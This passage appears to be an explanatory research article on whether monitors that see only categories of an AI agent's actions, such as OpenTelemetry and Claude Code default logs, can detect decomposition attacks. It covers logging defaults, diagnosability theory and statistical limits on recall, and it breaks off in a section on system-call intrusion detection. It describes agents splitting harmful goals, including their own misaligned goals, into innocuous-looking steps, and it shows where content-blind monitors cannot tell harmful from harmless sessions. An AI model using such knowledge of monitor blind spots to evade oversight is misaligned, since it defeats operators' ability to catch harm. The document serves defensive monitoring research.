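# Decomposition attacks on monitors that see only categorized agent actions

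## Agents, tool calls and the records that monitors read

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on the world through other programs. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork, and some also run a monitor, a second system that reads a record of the agent's behaviour and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Some monitors read the full record, while others get only a list of event types, such as "file read" or "command run", without the text of the file or the command. A decomposition attack pursues a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless alone, so it is hard to spot even with the full text. How well a monitor can detect such an attack from event types alone is an open question, and it matters in practice because a common logging standard omits that text by default.

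The language model inside an agent only writes text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the loop in which the model runs. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either a message or a tool call, which is a request to a program to do one thing, such as read a file or send an email. Software runs the program and adds the result to the conversation before the next step. A session is one continuous run of this loop, from the first instruction to the last action.

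An event log records the agent's actions in time order, with one entry per action. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call such logs semi-structured in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies. Each entry has fixed fields for the type of step, an identifier and the step that triggered it, while the questions, documents and answers are free text. This makes it easy to keep the fixed fields and discard the free text.

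### One task in three records

Suppose an employee asks an agent to add up October's supplier invoices and email the total to the accounts department. The agent makes five tool calls. An operator could record these calls in any of three ways.

| Step | Full content | Metadata | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the shared drive for "supplier invoices October"; gets three file names | search_files, 09:14:02, 96 bytes returned, success | File search |
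| 2 | Opens the invoice spreadsheet; gets 42 rows of suppliers and amounts | read_file, 09:14:05, 18 KB returned, success | File read |
| 3 | Runs a short script that adds up the amounts; gets "61,480.50" | run_command, 09:14:11, 9 bytes returned, success | Command run |
| 4 | Writes a one-page summary with the total | write_file, 09:14:19, 2 KB written, success | File write |
| 5 | Emails the summary to the accounts department | send_email, 09:14:26, 3 KB sent, success | Message sent |

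Content means the arguments the agent gave to each tool, the results, and the text of the conversation. Metadata covers the other facts about an action: tool name, time, size, and success or failure. A category is a label that many different actions share. A category-only monitor reads the category and, where the operator keeps it, the metadata, but never the content.

If the spreadsheet in step 2 instead held staff salaries and the email in step 5 went to a stranger's private address, the content column would record a theft. The metadata might differ by a few kilobytes, and the categories would stay the same.

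Researchers distinguish metadata from content in different ways. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) counts the tool's name, the length of its response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments as metadata. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) test "content-blind" detectors that receive at most tool names, the number of arguments and the length of the results. Tool names are much more specific than categories. One of Zavrak's data sets contains 2,084 different tools, which an event log with ten categories would reduce to ten labels. Results for a monitor that receives tool names therefore probably overstate how well a monitor that receives only categories would perform.

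### Why operators keep less than everything

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software keeps of its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large. Recording them can bring high storage costs and regulatory requirements, and different people may need access to operational data and to user data. For these reasons, logging software that follows the standard should not capture them by default. It records a tool's name but leaves out the arguments and results unless the developer opts in. In one of OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, an agent looks up the weather in Paris. The log entry for the tool call has the tool's name, an identifier and a type, but not the city named in the conversation.

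The default varies between tools and has changed over time. Earlier wording in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed software to capture prompts and answers if it offered a way to turn the capture off. AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, still records inputs and outputs unless the developer disables recording. Its documentation lists privacy, data transfer and performance as reasons to disable it.

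Reading records costs money even where storing them is cheap. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, point out that a single agent with several tools may produce dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of harmless agents run at the same time. When they had a language model check every action in a set of workplace sessions, it used an average of 47,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per session. Pramod and colleagues show in their cost model that the cost grows quickly with length if the monitor rereads the whole conversation at every new message. With n messages of equal length, such a monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 messages' worth of text. For a session of 50 messages, that is 1,275 messages' worth, compared with 50 for a monitor that reads each message once. A monitor that reads only the category of each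 action has less text to process, because a category is a word or two.

OpenTelemetry recommends that operators with a lot of data, or with sensitive data, store the content separately, with its own access rules, and put only a reference to it in the log. A monitor may then see only categories because it lacks permission to open the content, while a person with permission can open it when the alarm goes off. If nobody stored the content, nobody can check the alarm this way. Wang and colleagues write that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that logging left out.

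### What counts as a decomposition attack

Pramod and colleagues state the condition formally. Let h be a harmful goal and q₁, …, qₖ the requests into which a user splits it. Then

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The sign ⊨ here means "can accomplish". All the requests together accomplish the goal and no single request does.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets three requirements for its collection of test tasks for such attacks. The whole task must be harmful in itself, it must need a sequence of dependent steps that no single action could replace, and no step may be a harmful instruction when read alone. The last requirement is stricter than the formula, which allows a step to do real damage as long as it falls short of the final goal. Pramod and colleagues observe that agents working through a split task typically commit some lesser harm several requests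 before the last one, which gives a monitor that reads content a chance to catch it. If a task meets the stricter requirement, only the combination of steps reveals the harm.

Both versions concern content, which a category-only monitor never sees. It receives "message sent" for a harmless email and for an openly criminal one, whether or not anyone split the task. It sees only the pattern of the session, meaning which categories occur, in what order, how often and how fast. Splitting a task defeats such a monitor if the resulting pattern looks like ordinary work. The definition does not settle whether it usually does, so this has to be tested by experiment.

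### Who is doing the splitting

A user with a harmful goal can split a task into pieces and give them to an agent that never learns their purpose. An agent can also pursue a goal of its own through steps that fit its assigned work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats these as separate problems, calling the first misuse, with a malicious user as the adversary, and the second misalignment. To address misalignment, it proposes treating the model as an untrusted insider.

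When a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests, those requests stay in the conversation, where a monitor that reads content can try to piece them together. If an agent is instead pursuing its own goal, the user's requests may be entirely innocent, so the monitor has to look for evidence in the agent's actions or reasoning. A log of action categories contains neither the requests nor the reasoning, so the two cases look much more alike there.

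Most of the evidence on split tasks concerns cases where the user is the attacker. These include the tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues built and those that Pramod and colleagues took from an earlier data set, DecomposedHarm. They also include the best-known real case, an espionage campaign that used the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, disclosed the campaign in November 2025, and Kothamasu and colleagues describe how the attackers broke it into phases and subtasks. A separate field, AI control, studies agents with goals of their own.

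Much of the evidence on monitors that lack content concerns neither. Abbasi and colleagues study an outsider who plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and Zavrak studies an outsider who alters what goes into a tool or comes out of it. The agent is hijacked in both cases, and *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a security failure need not start with the agent's own intention. Zhang and colleagues mix several sources of harm: malicious requests, careless work on harmless requests, an outside attacker and a compromised agent. Research that predates agents assumes other adversaries or none. Work on hidden faults in machines assumes only that something breaks. Intrusion detection on ordinary programs is mostly aimed at outsiders, while audits of business event logs look for departures from procedure, whoever caused them. Results from these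 settings carry over only partly to split tasks, because a hijacked agent often changes course abruptly, and an agent working on a split task need not do so.

### Measuring a monitor

If 20 of 1,000 sessions are harmful, the base rate of harmful sessions is 2%. A monitor that flags 15 of those 20 has a recall of 75%. If it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless sessions, its false-positive rate is 10%, and the operator gets 113 alarms, of which 98 are false.

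Most monitors give each session a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two harmful sessions score 9 and 5, and two harmless ones score 6 and 2, the harmful session scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

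A good AUROC can go with a nearly useless stream of alarms. The share of alarms that are true, called precision, depends on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

One of the content-blind detectors in Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879. At the threshold they set from its training data, its recall was 77.1% and its false-positive rate was 19.2%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every true one, and it would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would fall to 0.004, or one true alarm in 250. Precision looks much higher in testing because test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test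 samples.

For that reason it makes more sense to fix the false-positive rate first and then measure recall. Pramod and colleagues do this with a limit of 10%, and they cite earlier work in which reviewers could examine only 2% of all sessions. An operator can set such a limit using harmless sessions alone, without knowing how common attacks are. Even 10% is generous, because with 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, it allows about 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need more than 80 hours to clear them.

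Recall also ignores when the alarm came. In the salary theft, an alarm after step 5 is too late to stop the email. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. They give credit only if the first alarm falls inside this window, because an earlier alarm stops a session in which the agent has not yet done anything wrong. Abbasi and colleagues and Zavrak both score finished sessions, so their recall counts attacks that could be found afterwards. This is useful for an investigation but does not prevent harm in that session.

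Published experiments have tested decomposition attacks against monitors that read content, and other attacks against monitors that do not, but none seems to have tested decomposition attacks against a category-only monitor. Such an experiment would have to measure what share of the sessions containing a decomposition attack the monitor flags, at a false-positive rate an operator can accept, and whether it flags them before the harm is done.

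## What a coding agent's event log contains by default

Claude Code reads and edits files, runs commands and calls outside services for a developer. An organization can have it send a record of this activity to the organization's log system. With the default settings, that record is close to what a category-only monitor would read. Anthropic documents each field in the record but not how much a monitor would catch, because it leaves detection to the customer. Claude Code sends only the raw events, and the customer's security software has to establish what is normal, connect sessions and raise alarms.

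Claude Code exports no events until someone configures it to. As of late November 2026, the exported events contain metadata but no prompt text, commands or file contents unless an administrator adds them.

### The main events

Claude Code can export three kinds of data: running totals, such as cost and lines of code; events; and traces, which link each prompt to the steps that followed it and are still in beta. The events make up the event log. There are more than two dozen types, and many concern set-up, such as a plugin loading or a user signing in. These are the main ones that record the work of a session:

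| Event | When Claude Code logs it | Main facts it holds by default |
|---|---|---|
| user_prompt | Someone submits a prompt | Length of the prompt |
| assistant_response | The model returns text | Length of the text, model |
| api_request | Claude Code sends a request to the model | Model, token counts, estimated cost, duration |
| api_refusal | The model refuses a request | Model, whether the refusal has a category |
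| tool_decision | A user, a setting or a classifier allows or refuses a tool call | Tool name, decision, source of the decision |
| tool_result | A tool finishes running | Tool name, success, duration, error type, sizes |
| subagent_completed | A helper agent returns its result | Type of helper, number of tool calls, running time |
| permission_mode_changed | The rules for approving actions change | Old mode, new mode |
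| mcp_server_connection | An outside tool server connects, disconnects or fails | Status, type of connection |

Each event also has a time, a session identifier and, if the developer signed in with a Claude account, an email address. All events resulting from one prompt share an identifier, so a monitor can count the actions each prompt led to. If a user spread one task over six prompts, the log would contain six prompt lengths and six groups of actions, but not the prompts' wording.

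For a category-only monitor, tool_result is the most important event. By default it records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, its duration in milliseconds, and the sizes of the input and result in bytes. If the call failed, the event also includes the error type, such as ENOENT (the code for a missing file), but not the full message.

The names of the built-in tools are almost as broad as categories. Read opens a file, Edit changes one, and Bash runs any command the developer's machine accepts. The Bash entries for listing a folder and installing a program differ only in size and duration. A few recent releases of Claude Code also sent a separate safety event, since withdrawn, that sorted tools into six classes: Bash, PowerShell, file, web, MCP and other. The "file" class covered reading, editing and searching files.

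MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way for outside programs to offer tools to an agent. By default, these events name every tool from a user-configured server "mcp_tool". A tool that looks up a calendar and one that posts to a ticket system therefore get the same label, though the events still include sizes and durations. Anthropic also replaces the name of a user-defined helper agent with "custom" and the name of a third-party plugin with "third-party", along with a fingerprint of the plugin's name so that an organization can count different plugins without recording their names. A monitor of Claude Code's default log would thus get far fewer distinct tool names than Zavrak's data contain.

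### Permission decisions and classifier verdicts

Before a tool runs, Claude Code decides whether to allow it and logs the decision as a tool_decision event. One field records whether the decision came from a setting, a script that the organization attached to this step, or the user, who can approve once, approve permanently, refuse or dismiss the prompt. The event also records the permission mode at the time, such as the default mode or one that accepts file edits automatically.

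In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews tool calls so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Since version 2.1.301, the log has recorded the classifier's verdict as "allow", "block", "no_verdict" or "unavailable". The last two mean the check gave no usable answer, in which case Claude Code denies the call. Anthropic warns that a check that fails partway can also return "block", so a cluster of blocks may come from an outage rather than the agent's actions.

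The classifier reviews the call itself, so its verdict adds a judgement about content to a log that otherwise has none. This gives a monitor more information than "command run" alone. But each verdict covers a single call, and in a decomposition attack the single calls look harmless. The verdicts are probably more useful against an agent that attempts something openly dangerous.

The model's own refusals are logged in a similar way. By default the log shows whether a refusal has a category, but an administrator must turn on more detailed logging to see which category it was, such as "cyber" or "bio".

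### The settings that add content

Five settings add content, and an administrator can turn each on separately.

| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS | The text of prompts |
| OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES | The text of the model's replies |
| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS | Commands, file paths, web addresses and other arguments; error messages; the real names of MCP servers and tools; the rule behind a classifier's block |
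| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT | Results such as file contents and command output, in traces only |
| OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES | The full requests to the model and its answers, with the whole conversation so far |

Anthropic's *Monitoring* page listed all five as disabled by default in September 2026, and the defaults were the same in late November. The option for replies follows the option for prompts unless someone sets it separately, so an administrator who turns on prompt logging also gets replies.

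Separate settings control whether the log includes tool arguments and results. With tool details on, a reviewer can see which command the agent ran but not the output of a successful command. Claude Code always removes the model's extended thinking, the reasoning it writes before answering, even when the log includes full requests and answers.

Anthropic's stated concern is that tool details can contain the same private material as the session itself, so it advises administrators to turn them on only if their log system is approved to store such material. Claude Code also ignores export settings in a code repository's own settings files, so that a project downloaded from elsewhere cannot start capturing content. Anthropic's example configuration for security work turns tool details on to audit commands and MCP calls, so the default, which protects privacy, doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks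 security teams can do without them.

### One session with and without content

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, running in auto mode, to change the dates in a web shop from month first to day first, run the tests and comment on the ticket. The table shows an invented but typical log of the session. It leaves out the requests to the model and most of the permission decisions.

| Step | Event | With the defaults | With all five settings on |
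|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user_prompt | 89 characters | "Order dates show month first. Put the day first, run the tests and comment on ticket 482." |
| 2 | tool_result | Grep, success, 35 ms, 24 bytes in, 71 bytes out | Searches the project for "formatDate"; finds three files |
| 3 | tool_result | Read, success, 6 ms, 34 bytes in, 2,140 bytes out | Opens dates.js; gets the code that formats dates |
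| 4 | tool_result | Edit, success, 12 ms, 188 bytes in, 164 bytes out | Swaps day and month in dates.js |
| 5 | tool_decision | Bash, accepted, classifier verdict "allow" | The command is "npm test", which runs the project's tests |
| 6 | tool_result | Bash, failure, ShellError, 8,420 ms | One of 64 tests fails because it expects the month first |
| 7 | tool_result | Edit, success, 11 ms, 171 bytes in, 158 bytes out | Changes the expected date in that test |
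| 8 | tool_result | Bash, success, 8,390 ms | Runs the tests again; all 64 pass |
| 9 | tool_result | mcp_tool, success, 410 ms, 96 bytes in, 58 bytes out | Posts a comment on ticket 482 about the new date format |

A reviewer can tell from the defaults who ran the session and when. They can also see that the agent searched, read and edited before it ran a command, that a command failed and a later one succeeded, and that the session ended with a call to an outside tool. Model request events would add which model the agent used and roughly what the session cost. With these facts, a reviewer can spot a session that is unusually long, expensive or full of errors.

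The default log is not enough to tell whether the agent did what the developer asked. In step 7, the agent makes an edit after a failed command, which is ordinary. The log would look much the same whether the agent had corrected its own mistake, updated an outdated test or weakened a test that had found a real fault. The content shows that the test was outdated, because it expected the old format and the developer had asked for a new one.

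Tool details alone would give only part of that answer. The reviewer would see the agent change the expected date, but would need the prompt to see the request that justified the change. The contents of dates.js, as the agent read them in step 3, would appear only with one of the last two settings. An administrator can thus turn on only the content relevant to a particular question.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions standardize

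Claude Code exports its data through OpenTelemetry, the standard that advises software not to record content by default. The standard covers how software sends this data, while separate conventions for generative AI cover which facts to record and what to call them. OpenTelemetry marks each field as required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in.

Every record of a tool call must include the operation name, which should be "execute_tool". If the call fails, the record must also include the type of error. The tool's name is recommended, as are its identifier, description and type where available. The type shows whether the tool runs on the agent's side, runs on the user's side or queries stored data. Arguments and results are opt-in. A log of successful calls could therefore meet the strict requirements with only "execute_tool" in each record, which is less information than a list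 of categories would provide.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for tool calls have no fields for input size, result size or permission decisions. Claude Code's log has all three, so a monitor built on it could use signals that another agent's standard log might lack. OpenTelemetry also includes tokens read from a cache (a store of text the model has already processed) in its input token count, while Claude Code reports them separately. For a request with 1,000 new tokens and 9,000 from the cache, OpenTelemetry's count would be 10,000 and Claude Code's would be 1,000, so a threshold set for one format would give wrong results on the other.

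For the agent as a whole, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* call for a name, identifier, description and version wherever the application provides them. Instructions and messages are again opt-in. The description is a short text such as "Helps with math problems". It could help a monitor that can't see content, because it indicates what kind of work to expect. For example, an agent for math problems that sends a lot of email would stand out.

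Besides citing cost, regulation and access as reasons to leave content out, OpenTelemetry attaches warnings to individual fields. Its *Gen AI* list marks tool arguments and results as possibly sensitive, and messages as likely to be. For definitions of the tools an agent can use, it warns only about size. OpenTelemetry accepts content in the main record if the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any applicable privacy rules, and gives a pre-production system as an example.

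The conventions are not final and still have the status "Development". In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that they had no official release there as of August 21. The levels described above come from the text before the move. Existing software that follows version 1.36.0 or earlier should also keep its old format by default until a user asks for the new one. Two products can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and produce different logs, so an organization has to check what each one sends.

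### Cowork and the choice of a default

Anthropic's Cowork is an agent in the Claude Desktop app that works on tasks in folders the user connects to it. Its events resemble Claude Code's, but a single setting on each device, otlpContentCapture, controls what content they include. Anthropic's *Configuration changelog* dates this setting to the June 25, 2026 release. It accepts five categories of content that correspond to Claude Code's five settings: prompts, replies, tool details, tool content, and the full requests and answers.

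According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, current versions of Claude Cowork send only metadata if nobody configures the setting that controls content. Some older versions sent prompts, replies and tool arguments by default for customers with Anthropic accounts, and Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that these versions keep doing so until they are updated. To exclude content in every version that supports the setting, an administrator has to set it explicitly to an empty list.

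Cowork's history shows that the default is set by the vendor's choice, not by a technical limit. The vendor can also change it while a monitor is in use. An organization whose monitor read prompt text from an older version would lose that text after an update, unless an administrator had listed the categories to keep.

Cowork's metadata also includes the paths of connected folders, whatever the setting, and a folder named after a client or a lawsuit can reveal what the work is about. For customers with Anthropic accounts, the metadata includes the user's email address. It always includes error messages from requests to the model, and Anthropic notes that such a message can repeat part of the request that caused it.

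Content missing from the events may still exist elsewhere. For example, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions through the separate Compliance API, and could use them to check an alarm based on metadata.

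## When a partial record can reveal a hidden fault

Since the 1990s, control engineers have studied what an observer can infer about a machine from an incomplete record of its events. Their theory of fault diagnosis gives conditions under which such a record always reveals a fault. When the record is ambiguous, a result from statistics limits how well any monitor can do. This work addresses missing information but not the deliberate splitting of a task, because the faults it studies are accidental breakdowns. Both results still apply to any record that omits information, including a log of action categories.

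### Events, masks and diagnosability

Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace the theory of diagnosability to problems at two companies. Ford wanted to find faulty components while a car was running, and Johnson Controls wanted to find them in heating and ventilation systems, where parts are hard to reach. Both had few sensors. A group at the University of Michigan and an engineer from Johnson Controls modelled such machines as discrete-event systems, which move between a limited number of states through distinct events such as "valve opens" or "pump starts". Meera Sampath's doctoral research at Michigan led to the 1995 paper that defined diagnosability.

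A run is any sequence of events the system can produce. Only some events appear in the record, and the fault is not one of them, since otherwise there would be nothing to diagnose. Cassez (2010), in *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems*, maps runs to records with a mask, a function M that gives each event either a label or nothing. If two events share a label, the observer knows that one of them happened but not which. In Cassez's example, events a and d both get the label 1, c gets the label 2, and b gets nothing, so the run a, b, c, b, d leaves the record 1, 2, 1. The categories in an event log are a mask of this kind.

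A fault f is diagnosable under M if there is a number n such that, for every run s that ends in f and every continuation t of at least n events,

M(w) = M(st) implies that w contains f, for every possible run w.

In other words, once n more events have followed the fault, no fault-free run could have left the same record. Lafortune and colleagues call this a strong requirement because it must hold for every occurrence of the fault and everything that could happen afterwards. An observer who knows the system can therefore detect every fault within n events of its occurrence, with no false positives.

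A fault is not diagnosable if, however long the observer waits, some faulty run still has the same record as some fault-free run. In the early 2000s two groups found a fairly quick test that puts two copies of the system's model side by side and searches for such a pair. Cassez also studied the fewest labels a mask can have while keeping faults diagnosable. For systems with clocks, this problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method. All these tests need a complete model of the system's normal and faulty behaviour.

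### A stuck valve and a choice of sensors

Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, applied the theory to a heating system in which both the pump and the valve can fail. A pressure sensor sits on the pump, and a flow sensor shows whether water passes through the valve. The alternative to the flow sensor is one that shows the position of the valve's stem. Suppose the controller has just opened the valve and started the pump:

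| Pump | Valve | Pressure | Flow | Stem position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Opens | Yes | Yes | Up |
| Works | Stuck closed | Yes | No | Down |
| Failed off | Opens | No | No | Up |
| Failed off | Stuck closed | No | No | Down |

With the pressure and flow sensors, the last two rows look identical. No water flows without a pump, whatever the valve does, and further commands to the valve change nothing, so the stuck valve is not diagnosable. If the engineer replaces the flow sensor with the stem sensor, all four rows differ, and Sampath and colleagues found that the system becomes diagnosable.

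The result also depends on which faults the engineer needs to tell apart. If the engineer only needs to know that something in this table has failed, the pressure and flow sensors are enough, because the first row differs from the other three.

A program called a diagnoser keeps a list of every state the system could be in, given the record so far, and marks each as normal or faulty. If pressure and flow both appear after the commands, the valve may be healthy or stuck open, since water passes either way. If the flow then stops while the pressure holds, every state left on the list has the valve stuck closed, so the diagnoser can report the fault.

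Some faults leave no trace until someone uses the part. A heating valve that is stuck closed looks like a healthy closed valve until someone needs heat. Sampath and colleagues therefore used a weaker version of diagnosability, which requires detection only after a relevant command, such as "open valve". In another scenario, a controller fails in the "on" position and never orders the valve to close. Nobody can then tell an open valve from one that is stuck open, but the weaker definition doesn't count this as a failure of diagnosis.

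### How long the observer has to wait

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, compares four small systems in which the error itself is invisible. In none of them can an observer detect the error the moment it happens. In two, the observer can detect it within a fixed number of steps. In another, the records with and without the error stay identical forever. The last can keep producing its ordinary label for any number of steps after an error before it switches permanently to a different one, so the observer will eventually detect the error, but with no fixed limit on the delay.

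A-diagnosability is a looser standard for systems with random behaviour. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) describes it as detecting any fault with probability one, without requiring every path to reveal the fault within a finite delay.

A guarantee of detection within 50 events would be little use against an agent that does its damage in five. Prevention needs a stronger property, predictability, which *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) defines as the ability to raise an alarm before every fault and never raise one unless a fault is bound to follow. This is possible only if the system passes through a state that is still normal but leads inevitably to the fault, and the monitor can recognize that state from the record before the fault occurs.

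Time stamps can make up for some missing detail. In one of Cassez's examples, an observer without a clock must watch for event a and then for both b and c. With a clock, the time of a shows which of the other two to watch for, so the observer never needs more than one sensor at a time. Similarly, a log that records both categories and times may distinguish runs that have the same categories in the same order.

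### The limit on any monitor

Nobody has a model of an AI agent as complete as the one for the heating system, and almost any record of action categories could have an innocent explanation. But some records are more common in harmful sessions than in harmless ones, and a monitor can use that difference.

Let P(x) be the share of harmless sessions that leave the record x, and Q(x) the share of harmful sessions that do. A record here is the log of a whole session, including any times and sizes in it. A monitor's recall is the sum of Q(x) over the records it flags, and its false-positive rate is the sum of P(x) over the same records. The difference between recall and false-positive rate is greatest if the monitor flags exactly those records for which Q(x) is larger than P(x). Since P and Q each add up to 1, the excess of Q on those records equals the excess of P on all the others, so each excess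 is half the total difference. This gives the limit:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Statisticians call the right-hand side the total variation distance. It is 0 if every record is as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, and 1 if the two kinds of session never leave the same record. The inequality limits any monitor that sees only the record, whether it is a simple rule, a language model or a human reviewer, and more training data cannot raise that limit. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to limit the success of privacy attacks on generative models.

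Suppose sessions leave only three types of record:

| Record type | Harmless sessions (P) | Harmful sessions (Q) | Q ÷ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.00 |

The differences are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, and half their sum is 0.10, so recall can be at most 15% at a false-positive rate of 5%. A monitor that flags every C record reaches this limit and misses the 85% of harmful sessions that leave A or B records.

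At lower false-positive rates, even the best monitor may fall short of the limit. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, presents a result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson that, for any given false-positive rate, the best monitor flags the records with the highest ratio of Q to P first. If the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 2%, the monitor can flag a random 40% of C records, which gives a recall of 6%. The inequality alone would allow 12%. The best possible AUROC in this example is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

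Small differences can add up over a long session. Suppose A, B and C are types of single entries instead of whole records, and each session consists of independent entries with these frequencies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), is another measure of the difference between P and Q, and it grows in proportion to the number of independent entries. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. The divergence here is about 0.053 per entry, so the distance is at most 0.51 for ten entries, compared with 0.10 for one. From 38 entries on, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the distance. A long harmful session could therefore be much easier to detect than a short one, but only if it keeps differing from ordinary work. A single unusual step among many ordinary ones would not add up this way.

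The entries in a real log depend on one another, which makes the distance hard to calculate. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) shows that approximating the distance between label sequences from two systems with hidden states is #P-hard, even with complete models of both systems, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. An operator usually has only samples of sessions, but can get a lower bound on the distance by testing a monitor. For example, the content-blind detector of Abbasi and colleagues had 77.1% recall and a 19.2% false-positive rate in their test data on hijacked agents. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a distance of at least about 0.58 in that data.

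### What happens when categories merge

Suppose the log gives A and C the same label. The merged label covers 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75 of harmless sessions and 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 of harmful ones, and B still covers 0.25 of each. Harmful sessions produce C more often and A less often than harmless ones, but these differences cancel out under the shared label, so the limit falls from 0.10 to zero. Every monitor of this log has a recall equal to its false-positive rate, so it does no better than flagging sessions at random.

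Merging can lower the limit or leave it unchanged but can never raise it. Anyone with the detailed log can merge the labels themselves and then apply whatever rule works on the merged log, so the best monitor of the detailed log is at least as good. The arithmetic gives the same answer, because the difference between two sums is never larger than the separate differences added together:

|(P(A) + P(C)) − (Q(A) + Q(C))| ≤ |P(A) − Q(A)| + |P(C) − Q(C)|.

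Similarly, a coarser mask cannot make an undiagnosable fault diagnosable, because two runs with the same detailed record also have the same merged record.

Merging labels can also reduce a monitor's recall without changing the total variation distance. If B and C share a label instead, that label covers 0.30 of harmless sessions and 0.40 of harmful ones, and the distance is still 0.10. But a monitor limited to a 5% false-positive rate can flag only a sixth of the merged records, chosen at random, so its recall falls from 15% to 6.7%. The choice of which labels to merge can therefore matter as much as the number of categories.

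A real monitor may still work better with fewer categories, because it has to estimate P and Q from examples. With ten categories, a session of 20 actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and almost none of them will appear in the training data. Merging rare labels can make the estimates more reliable and bring the monitor's performance closer to the limit, even if merging also lowers the limit.

### A guarantee and an average

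Diagnosability is a worst-case guarantee, so a single fault-free run that leaves the same record as a faulty run can break it, however rare that fault-free run is. Suppose every harmful session leaves the same record, and one in 1,000 harmless sessions also leaves it. Diagnosability fails because a monitor that sees this record can never be certain the session was harmful. But a monitor that flags the record still catches every harmful session, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

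The statistical limit is an average over sessions whose behaviour stays the same, so it can be high even when the monitor cannot detect one kind of harm at all. If that kind makes up 1% of harmful sessions and always leaves an ordinary record, missing all of it lowers the monitor's recall by only one percentage point.

A monitor that sees only the categories of an agent's actions cannot guarantee in general that it will detect a hidden fault. The invoice task and the salary theft described earlier produce the same categories, and once the session is over, no further entries will distinguish them. Such a monitor may still have a useful average detection rate, which researchers have to measure on real or realistic sessions. Both that average and the limit change if the agent adapts.

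## Intrusion detection from sequences of system calls

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of New Mexico tried to detect break-ins using only the names of a program's actions. Their work is the closest precedent for a category-only monitor because they deliberately ignored the content of each action. It addresses only part of the question, because their attackers exploited faults in programs and did not split a task into harmless-looking steps.

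A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Each call has a name, such as "open", and arguments, such as the name of the file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues kept the names and their order but ignored the arguments and the timing. The Unix systems they used had about 180 different calls, so the record resembled an event log with about 180 categories.

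The idea came from the immune system, which recognizes foreign material by short fragments of protein. The researchers wanted an equally compact way to recognize a program's normal behaviour. They chose programs that run with special privileges, such as mail servers, because an intruder who takes over one gains its privileges. These programs also repeat a few jobs, while human users' behaviour varies widely and changes over time.

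### The sliding window

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, illustrate the method with a program that normally makes these seven calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

The call "mmap" places a file in memory. A window three calls wide moves along the list one call at a time, and the detector stores every distinct sequence it finds. The first four windows are all different and the fifth repeats the first, so the database of normal behaviour has four sequences. Now suppose a later run has "mmap" instead of "read" as its sixth call:

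| Window | Calls | In the database? | Differences from the nearest normal sequence |
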